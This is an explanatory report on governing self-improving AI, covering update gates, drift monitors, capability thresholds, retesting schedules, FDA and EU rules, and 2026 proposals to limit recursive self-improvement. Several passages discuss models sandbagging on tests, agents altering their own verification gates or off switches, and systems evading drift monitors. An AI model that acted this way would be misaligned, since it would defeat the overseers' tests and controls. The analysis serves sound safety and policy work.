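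For language models, the provable ball is tiny. Scrivens calculates that it would have room for about two steps of training in a model with 7 billion weights, while a real training run takes thousands. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Scrivens used a larger ball based on an estimate of *L*. All 50 changes inside it were "safe", but so were 92 of the 100 outside it. "Safe" meant only that the model's errors in predicting text stayed below a limit. Distance from a shelf is a natural safety margin for a robot, but it is much less clear how to measure how close a language model is to helping with a burglary.

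### Harm that builds up over many changes

Small losses of safety can add up, just as small gains in ability do. If the accountancy firm's agent waits for the second signature 99 per cent of the time, and the gate allows each update to lower that rate by 1 percentage point, 30 approved updates could lower it to 69 per cent.

Medical statisticians call this "bio-creep". Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon, who examined it in updates to software that makes medical predictions. TRUST could in principle have the same problem because it tolerates small losses, though in Gao and colleagues' tests the average fall from an earlier peak was only 0.05 points.

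The obvious remedy is to compare every version with the original. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, built a monitor that does this. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. After each answer, the software wrote a new prompt that pointed out faults, and the model tried again, up to 20 times. The monitor combined four signals into a Goal Drift Index, which measures how far the answer has moved from the first one:

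drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

"Distribution" compares the overall pattern of recent answers with the original pattern, and "structure" covers features such as length and layout. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and the 0.44 limit using a small set of practice tasks that people had checked for drift. The process stopped if drift passed the limit, the answer broke all its rules, quality seemed likely to fall back, or the answers had stopped improving.

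| Tasks | First quality score | Final quality score | Average drift | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Performance improved least on the truthfulness tasks, where all the problems occurred. More than half of the rule violations involved making things up, and most of the others involved overconfidence. Average drift stayed below the limit, but drift was still rising on 68 of the 189 tasks.

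These results are weak evidence that the monitor kept the model safe. Sahoo and colleagues never ran the same tasks without it, so nobody can tell whether it prevented anything. The model improved its answers through new prompts and did not retrain, so the experiment says little about systems that change their weights. The paper also contradicts itself about how many tasks settled on a stable answer, giving both 27.5 and 91.5 per cent for the same 173 out of 189. (The second figure is correct.)

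A more basic weakness is that the index measures difference, not harm. Correcting a badly wrong answer can completely change its meaning and layout, while deleting "not" from a safety instruction changes the text very little. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a system designed to evade the monitor might succeed, and that drift from the first version is a poor guide if that version was already misaligned.

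Gradual change can also damage a system's ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of a program that sorts cases with a polynomial, a formula that can draw a more complicated boundary each time it gains a term. If the dental assistant used one to predict which patients will miss their appointments, each new term would look like an improvement because it would fit the past records a little better. With enough terms, the formula would fit every past patient perfectly, including the flukes, but might be useless for predicting whether new patients will attend.

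Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system must have a fixed limit on its capacity, roughly the variety of patterns it can fit, to keep a general guarantee that it can learn. The limit has to cover all the versions the system might reach, taken together. They therefore propose accepting a change only if it improves the score on fresh data by a set margin and keeps capacity under a cap that depends on the amount of training data. Capacity is easy to calculate for a polynomial, but this would be much harder for an agent that writes its own programs.

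Comparing each new version with the original and capping the total change both help against gradual harm. They help less when a single change causes harm that appears only later. For example, Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent became unsafe after a single highly rated refund. The agent's memory of that refund might well have passed a test on unrelated requests.

### Changes that never reach the gate

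A gate checks only the changes sent through it. If the accountancy firm's gate covers only nightly training, the agent can still be changed by a note it writes, a new tool that staff connect, or a manual that a client emails. The firm could also send notes and tools through the gate, but running a full set of tests before the agent reads each email would be too slow.

The agent might also change the gate itself. Wu and colleagues require a "protected verification layer", which keeps the test data, the acceptance rule and the record of past attempts where no proposed change can rewrite them. The record needs protection as much as the rest. Suppose a software fault resets the count of attempts to zero every night, and the agent proposes one worthless change each morning. Each change would have the 2.5 per cent chance of acceptance meant for a first attempt, so the chance of at least one being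 accepted in 90 days would be about 90 per cent, instead of the 5 per cent the firm planned for.

The drawback of keeping the gate fixed is that tests go out of date. Once an agent answers every question correctly, the questions can no longer distinguish a better version from a worse one, and someone has to replace them. Wu and colleagues say that a change to the tests needs its own justification, and that approval under the old rule does not carry over. In practice, this probably means people have to approve changes to the gate, even if software approves everything else.

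Finally, the firm has to put every new version through the gate before installing it, including any successor that the developer trained elsewhere.

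## Retesting systems that keep changing

Developers can limit a few dangerous abilities, such as getting into locked files, instead of restricting how a system improves. They set a capability threshold for each ability (a measured level that triggers new safety duties or a halt) and retest the system as it changes.

Large AI companies already build their safety policies around thresholds. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve developers have published such policies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have thresholds for the ability to do AI research, which matters most for building successors.

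### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. Google DeepMind last revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. The published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but still used it to classify a new model in September.

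| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (thresholds as worded in September 2025) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | High: the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: AI research is fully automated, shown either by a superhuman research agent or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. | Acceleration: people have used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation: the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost; or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. |
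| What triggers an assessment | A new frontier model, a much more capable agent for internal use, or a major change in how people can use an existing model. | Regular tests meant to give warning before a model reaches a threshold. | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models. |
| What follows | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. | Stronger security and a written case that the model is safe. | Security research, close monitoring of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour and outside review of risk reports. |

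These thresholds are far apart. If AI had doubled a company's pace of progress, the company could have reached Anthropic's threshold but would be well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind's wording gives no number, so its staff would have to decide what counts as "substantially".

The companies' thresholds also differ in timing. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold applies once progress has sped up, while Anthropic's also applies if the company expects the pace of progress to double. OpenAI intends its superhuman research agent threshold as an early sign and its fivefold speed-up as a late one. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI does not explain what would make a research agent superhuman. It also points out that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, for biological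 and cyber risks but not for self-improvement.

Anthropic's July revision excluded cases where discoveries become harder to find and AI helps just enough to keep progress at its old pace. These cases don't meet the threshold, even though progress would have been far slower without AI, because the trend might continue. That is sensible for a threshold meant to detect the start of a runaway process, which Anthropic says has been hard to define, but it leaves out steady improvement.

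An agent could also become dangerous without getting any better at AI research, so companies need separate thresholds for abilities such as hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, limited what users could do with the model, and then released it, so reaching a threshold does not necessarily keep a model off the market. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs.

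### From fixed triggers to judgement

The companies' early policies had more mechanical triggers for new tests. Many relied on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer doubles that computing power and its algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

In 2023, OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic's trigger was a fourfold rise or three months of other improvements, and Google DeepMind's, in 2024, was a sixfold rise or three months of progress in fine-tuning. To see how often this would require a test, take an example from Anthropic's current policy, in which effective compute rises ninefold in a year. The number of months before it has risen by a factor of *k* is

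12 × ln(*k*) / ln(9)

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it doubles in 3.8 months, rises fourfold in 7.6 and sixfold in 9.8. If progress became twice as fast, effective compute would rise 81-fold in a year (9 × 9), and each of these intervals would halve. Unlike a fixed number of months, a compute trigger adjusts automatically to the pace of development.

A compute trigger also misses many improvements. The dental assistant can fill its notes for a year without any increase in the computing power used to train it. The additional time limits were meant to catch such improvements, but Anthropic extended its limit from three months to six in October 2024 because frequent deadlines had led its teams to run tests when they could have been improving the tests.

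Today Anthropic has no fixed compute trigger. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. This is more flexible than a fixed trigger, but somewhat circular, because the company has to test a model to know whether it is significantly more capable.

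### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had said in a safety report that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the safety report was about a single model and the filing was about the direction of the company's research.

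The decision followed months of uncertainty. In August, Anthropic had said that early signs pointed to an acceleration of less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's private version of the report. Most researchers working on the question at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

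Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A duty that begins at exactly 2 will therefore depend on judgement, which is a reason to introduce the lighter duties earlier. Anthropic's policy suggests it may be sensible to add lower thresholds that are easier to measure.

Allowing for expectations also makes sense because test scores lag behind the research that produces them. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test. The filing does not identify the future models, and Anthropic removed its forecasts from the material METR could publish.

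The practical consequences are fairly modest. Anthropic does not plan to stop AI development, but it plans to log all critical work on it and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour, including by its own models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The current policy requires a delay only in limited circumstances, such as when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

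### Why tests understate ability

A test can show that a system can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not draw out its full ability. Drawing out that ability is called elicitation.

Elicitation can go wrong in ordinary ways. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had hidden much ability, but customers could have used either technique as soon as they had access to the model.

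Users also have more time than testers. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of getting into a locked file on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that a tester who makes 50 attempts sees no success at all is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

A thief who makes 500 attempts has a 99 per cent chance of getting in at least once and would probably get the file, even though the tester would probably report a score of zero.

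Users may also have a better harness, like the one that raised Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3. Developers can reduce this error by testing with the best harness they have, switching off refusals in the test copy, and training that copy on the task. They should also retest an old model when a better harness appears, even if its weights have not changed.

Anthropic's first policy aimed for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from danger. The company later dropped this requirement because it could not predict the right buffer size with any confidence. That uncertainty is a good reason to avoid claiming precision, but it also makes a buffer more necessary.

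Tests can also become too easy. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a good model from a better one. In February, Anthropic had already said that ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

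A model might recognise a test and perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Training a copy of the model on the task makes it harder for the model to hold back. Testers can also look at real work, since an agent that fails a scripting test but writes excellent scripts for a client the next day was holding back on the test.

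### Medical devices that keep learning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to decide how to handle medical products that change after approval. Suppose a company sells software that marks suspected cavities on dental X-rays and wants to retrain it every three months. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA, which would slow down these quarterly updates.

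In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI devices, the plan has three parts:

1. A description of the modifications. The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make, how often it will make them, and whether all devices will receive the same update.
2. A modification protocol. The maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test each new version and install it, and sets the results that a version must achieve.
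3. An impact assessment. The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how it will control the risks.

The X-ray company might promise that every new version will find at least 90 per cent of the cavities in a fixed set of images, with no more than five false alarms per hundred healthy teeth. It can then install a new version without another submission, as long as that version meets both targets. The plan could also cover a new make of X-ray machine, but it could not cover turning the software into a test for oral cancer, because changes must stay within the device's intended use.

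The maker generally must file a new submission to change the plan, so it cannot quietly lower the pass mark after poor training results. Another rule limits gradual drift between products. Many makers obtain clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, they must compare theirs with the version that the FDA reviewed, not the updated one.

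The FDA authorised an early plan in February 2020 for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. But there is little experience with devices that learn continuously. When the FDA first proposed these plans in 2019, it noted that the AI devices it had authorised typically had "locked" algorithms, which do not change in use. Makers can also install a covered update without a new submission, so the public authorisation records contain little information about how updated versions perform.

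Parts of this system would suit the accountancy firm's agent well, especially the comparison with the reviewed version and the protection of the pass mark. The description of modifications is much harder to transfer. Unlike "marks cavities on X-rays", an intended use such as "does office work" rules out very little, and nobody can write a test for each task that staff will give the agent next year.

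The FDA also mainly checks whether a device still works well enough. X-ray software that exceeds its target by finding 99 per cent of cavities poses no threat, but an agent that gets into 99 per cent of locked files could be dangerous. For a general-purpose agent, the developer could reverse the plan by leaving the useful tasks open, listing the tools and accounts the agent may use, and setting upper limits on dangerous abilities.

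### The EU's rules on learning and modification

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a similar provision for "high-risk" systems, such as software that employers use to select job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that continues to learn after release, however, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation.

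Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it later learns from. Suppose recruitment software ranks men slightly higher for a job, the employer hires mostly from the top of the list, and the software then trains on the people hired. Each round would strengthen the original bias. The provider has to design the system to remove or reduce this risk as far as possible.

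These high-risk duties do not apply yet, so it is unclear how strictly authorities will interpret them. They are difficult to apply to a general-purpose agent mainly because whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on what people use it for. If the accountancy firm starts using its agent to sift job applications, the agent may become high-risk without any change to its weights, notes or tools, and the firm may take on the provider's duties. A rule based on use can respond to this change, which a test of the agent's abilities would miss. But the rule would not address an agent that became a much better hacker while its official job stayed the same.

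General-purpose models have separate rules. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model itself. The main test is whether

computing power used for the modification > ⅓ × computing power used to train the original model

If the company does not know the second figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of a fixed threshold. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

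Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and another company trains it further each night with 10²⁰. Even if the Commission added all the nights together, the company would need 100,000 nights, or about 274 years, to reach a third of the original training compute. The model could change a great deal in the first month. Notes, tools and extra computing time during use do not count toward that third.

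The Commission designed this test to decide who is responsible for a modified model, and it would not work as a test for dangerous improvement. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the test at first. When the original provider retrains its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model at a later stage of its lifecycle, and the provider's duties continue.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is closer to what retesting needs. Companies that sign it agree to update their safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They must also update a report sooner if a change, such as new tools or more computing time during use, seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. This approach suits a general-purpose agent because it does not require a list of future tasks.

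### How often to retest

The right interval depends on how close a system is to a dangerous level and how fast it is improving. If the rate of improvement is steady, the longest safe wait before the next test is

*T* = (*D* − *A* − *m*) / *g* − *d*

where *D* is the danger level, *A* is the ability measured in the last test, *m* is a margin for error, *g* is the gain per day, and *d* is the number of days needed to run the test and act on it.

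For the accountancy firm's agent, *D* is 20 per cent, *A* is 5 per cent and *g* is 0.3 percentage points a night. Suppose the testers allow 6 points for a better scaffold and 3 for chance, and need five days to test the agent and respond. The first retest should then begin after

(20 − 5 − 9) / 0.3 − 5 = 15 nights

By then the agent's success rate will be 9.5 per cent, and the same calculation gives a second interval of zero. The firm should stop the updates or restore the original version straight away, even though the measured rate is less than half the danger level. The interval between tests has to shrink as a system approaches its limit, and a fixed monthly test would have come too late the first time.

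The firm could gain some time by stopping the agent from improving during each test. Resetting it weekly would help more, and the firm could then run the full test less often.

The formula depends on a steady rate of improvement, but real systems sometimes improve suddenly. The firm should therefore also retest when the agent receives a new tool, scaffold, underlying model or permission, without waiting for the next scheduled test. It should check the agent's behaviour at the same time. For a model that changes as often as Cursor's, the developer could run a short test on every version and a full one on a schedule.

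Frontier companies have more trouble estimating *g* because the pace of progress is changing. If AI progress is now about twice as fast as before, six months between assessments allows as much change as a year used to. A three-month maximum would be more prudent, with a compute threshold that triggers earlier testing if progress is faster, and a test before a new model starts helping to build the next one. Anthropic found in 2024 that a three-month deadline left too little time to improve its tests, but one team could develop better tests while another ran the existing ones.

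## Proposed limits on recursive self-improvement

Testing a new model before it helps build the next one takes time, and a company racing its competitors may not want to wait. In 2026, politicians, scientists and AI companies proposed rules that would make companies wait, ask permission or stop. Some would affect work companies do every day, while others would forbid only things no AI system can do yet.

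### Human approval as the test

An early proposal came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Their statement from Beijing in March 2024 listed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The limit covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

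The rule covers what a system is able to do, so a system that could copy itself onto another computer would break it even without ever having tried. Testers could therefore find the problem before it did any harm. The condition about human approval is much weaker. An AI assistant at a dental clinic improves itself slightly when it notes that a patient needs a ground-floor room. If the developer approved all such notes in advance by giving the assistant somewhere to write, the rule allows a lot of unsupervised improvement. If someone has to approve each note, the clinic gains little from having the assistant keep them.

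Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who signed the Beijing statement, called in 2026 for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. Such a ban would still allow any process in which people take part, including the kind of assistance that METR found had sped up Anthropic's research. Companies might accept it readily, since it would not restrict anything they do today, but for the same reason it would not slow them down.

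In September 2026 a group of heads of state and government issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which favoured managing the risks internationally. Mark Brakel is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed the call as the first recognition by heads of state that companies cannot manage these risks alone. He also wanted countries to press companies to immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe, repeating an appeal by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. This proposal is broader than Bengio's ban because it could cover models that only assist researchers. But somebody would have to decide when research had made self-improvement safe, and a company that wanted to continue could claim that it already had.

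### Two bills in Congress

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act in late September. *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill, relying on CNBC's report of a summary that Khanna had shared. The bill would prohibit recursive self-improvement, along with any model that alters its basic goals or the controls people use to contain it and switch it off. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity, so it would work more like a licensing system than a permanent ban. The agency would concentrate on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and would license both training and deployment.

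The part about objectives and controls covers a danger that a limit on ability would miss. A system that disables its own off switch becomes much harder to stop, even though it gets no better at hacking. But this part might not help the accountancy firm whose agent stopped waiting for a second signature, because the developer's software, not the agent, made that change.

The effect of the other part depends on whether the final text defines recursive self-improvement as narrowly as Anthropic does, or broadly enough to stop a model from writing training code. A clear definition is especially important because employees who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties. Before an engineer installs a model that an earlier model helped to train, she should be able to tell whether she needs a licence.

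Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much broader measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it publicly.

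The bill uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which the EU also uses for models posing systemic risk. It halts both new development and modifications to the systems it covers. If it didn't halt modifications, a company could respond to the pause by repeatedly retraining its existing model. But the halt on modifications needs an exception for repairs. Without one, a developer who discovered that a model would help users write malware would have to withdraw the model or leave it unfixed.

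A fixed threshold also becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose a company needs 10²⁵ operations to train a dangerous model today, and its algorithms become twice as efficient every year. In three years it will need

10²⁵ / 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁴

operations, which is well below the threshold. The department would have to keep lowering the number, or combine it with tests of ability.

The bill partly deals with this by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the last characteristic is very broad. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment modified their own functions when they improved their editing tools, and any capable coding agent could do the same if its scaffold let it edit the right files.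 The ban would be easier to apply if it named particular functions, such as the off switch or the software that records what the agent does.

Neither bill has become law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Casar was still promoting his bill on 30 November. Bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, gave Sanders and Casar credit for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

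### OpenAI's ceiling on capability

OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman support limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it became too intelligent for people to understand (Diario TI, *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*). These limits would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people could still oversee what the models were doing.

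Under this proposal, a company could still let its models do all the research, provided that the resulting system stayed below the ceiling, so recursive self-improvement as such would not be limited. In principle that is a strength, because the company could not avoid the limit by switching to another method of improvement. But the tests would have to detect improvement by every method, which OpenAI's preferred measure does not do.

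OpenAI proposes using perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of words (strictly, tokens) and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity is better.

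Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It also would not reflect gains from a better harness, like the one that raised GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, because changing the harness does not change the model's perplexity on a fixed text. Perplexity also does not show which abilities a model has gained. A model might become much better at hacking while its average perplexity over all texts barely changed, or it might get better at predicting chemistry papers and police reports without becoming more dangerous.

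The proposal relies on agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be or what should happen to a company that breaks it.

### Amodei's waiting period

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI systems, and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a broader limit on the pace of frontier development.

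Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that regulators could block a model's internal training and use as well as its commercial release. Blocking internal use matters because a company may use a model in research long before the public sees it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that, under the fifth principle, the authorities could stop a company from training or using a model whose abilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards.

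The speed limit is the most original part of the plan. Amodei sees recursive self-improvement as a spectrum and thinks people are wrong to treat it as either happening or not. At one end, models make the arithmetic on a chip more efficient or write code to filter data, which companies have had them do for years. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without any human intervention or understanding. He calls this "full RSI" and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt.

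*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal for a waiting period, during which nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. The period would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could increase it substantially. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

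To enforce a waiting period, an inspector would need to know when the company finished training the model and whether anyone had since used it for prohibited work. She would not have to judge whether AI had done 40 or 60 per cent of the research, a problem that defeats other partial limits.

Anthropic is trying a shorter wait on itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that safety and security work is exempt, and that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November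 to January, to improve security and alignment.

The table compares the proposals that are specific enough to set side by side.

| Proposal | Who must comply | What it covers | What it leaves out | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Nobody, legally | A system's copying or improving itself, including by creating successors | Anything that people approve and assist with | Whoever gives the approval | No end date |
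| Khanna's bill | Mainly the largest US developers | Recursive self-improvement; a model's changes to its own objectives or controls | Activities that the agency approves | A new federal agency | Until safeguards exist and the agency approves |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Developers of advanced AI, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations | New development; changes to covered systems; systems able to modify their own functions | Less advanced systems | A new federal department | The pause lasts until the department issues rules; the ban on superintelligence is permanent |
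| OpenAI's ceiling | Frontier companies that agree to it | Any gain that takes a model past the ceiling, if tests detect it | Gains below the ceiling | The companies together | The ceiling rises as safety improves |
| Amodei's proposed law | Companies at or near the frontier | Using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models | Work that does not enhance capabilities | A qualified agency | 60 to 90 days per model at first |
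| Anthropic's trial | Anthropic | Using a new frontier-advancing model in research on capabilities | Safety and security work | Anthropic | 14 days per model |

### What a wait does to the pace

Suppose each model helps to build the next one, and may start only after waiting *w* days. If building then takes *b* days, the number of generations in a year is at most

365 / (*w* + *b*)

Even if building took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait 6, and a 90-day wait 4. If building took 30 days, the limits would be 8, 4 and 3.

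Today the wait would make less difference. If a generation takes 120 days, a 14-day wait lengthens it by about 12 per cent, a 60-day wait by 50 per cent and a 90-day wait by 75 per cent. Anthropic's trial is therefore a very mild restriction for now, but it would matter much more if a new model could design and train its successor in a week.

These figures assume that research stops during the wait, which it would not. The company's people would continue working and so would its older models. If work during the wait goes at a fraction *s* of the speed that the new model would allow, the delay per generation is only

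*w* × (1 − *s*)

as long as the older model does not finish the job before the wait ends. If the older model works half as fast as the new one, a 14-day wait costs the company 7 days, a 60-day wait 30 days and a 90-day wait 45 days.

Under the formula, a new model that is hardly better at research than the old one causes hardly any delay, because *s* is close to 1. The delay is greatest when a new model is much better, which is when people most need time to study it. A flat pause on all research would not adjust in this way.

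A required waiting period between model generations limits how often one model can help build the next, but not how much better each model is. A company that could build only four generations a year might put more computing power into each. The waiting period therefore works better alongside limits on measured ability.

### What the wait leaves open

Amodei's rule applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by dividing one large improvement among five models, none of them significantly better than the one before. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed the full waiting period.

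The new model could also improve during the wait. The rule forbids using it to enhance future frontier models, but the company could still give it a better scaffold or let it collect notes from 90 days of work for customers. By the time the company could use it for research, it might be a considerably better researcher than the model people had studied. Testers should therefore examine it again at the end of the wait, with its new notes and tools.

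Delayed use creates a similar gap. Suppose customers ask the model to solve hard programming problems during its first 60 days, and the company saves the answers. On day 61, the company could train a successor on all of them without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the law would have to cover material the model produced during the wait as well as direct use of the model.

The exemption for safety work is sensible, since a main purpose of the wait is to give people time to make the next model safer, but it is hard to define. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began largely as safety research and turned out to make chatbots far more useful. Similarly, if a new model finds a mistake in how its successor's practice tasks reward good answers, fixing the mistake may make the successor both safer and more capable. A company could therefore speed up its capabilities research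 through exempt work even if it was honest about its aims. The agency could require companies to record exempt projects in advance, and could delay the use of any result that greatly improved a model's abilities.

Anthropic's promise also covers only what Anthropic does. If Anthropic sold access to a model on its first day, another company might do research with it that Anthropic's own staff could not yet do. Amodei's proposed law would be better in this respect if it restricted use of the model by every frontier company, not just the one that trained it.

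### Openness and control by incumbents

Some opponents think that strict rules would be more dangerous than the systems they restrict. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued in a 2023 essay that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build them. He favoured openness, so that many people could study the models and use them to defend themselves. He also thought that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development, because nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm.

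Howard was writing before AI did much AI research, but his argument applies here. If only a few licensed companies could use the best models to build better ones, they might pull even further ahead of everyone else. A waiting period addresses this concern better than a licence does, since it delays the leading companies and gives others time to catch up. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants models to be open from the start. Anyone who can download a model's weights can use them for research the same day, so a waiting period would have to delay the publication of any open model it covered.

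Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a related objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He says Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down, and he expects established companies to write the rules in their own favour. Officials can misuse a power to block models, so a law would need appeals and time limits to restrain them. But Amodei's rules would bind only companies at or near the frontier, so most small companies would be exempt unless they caught up.

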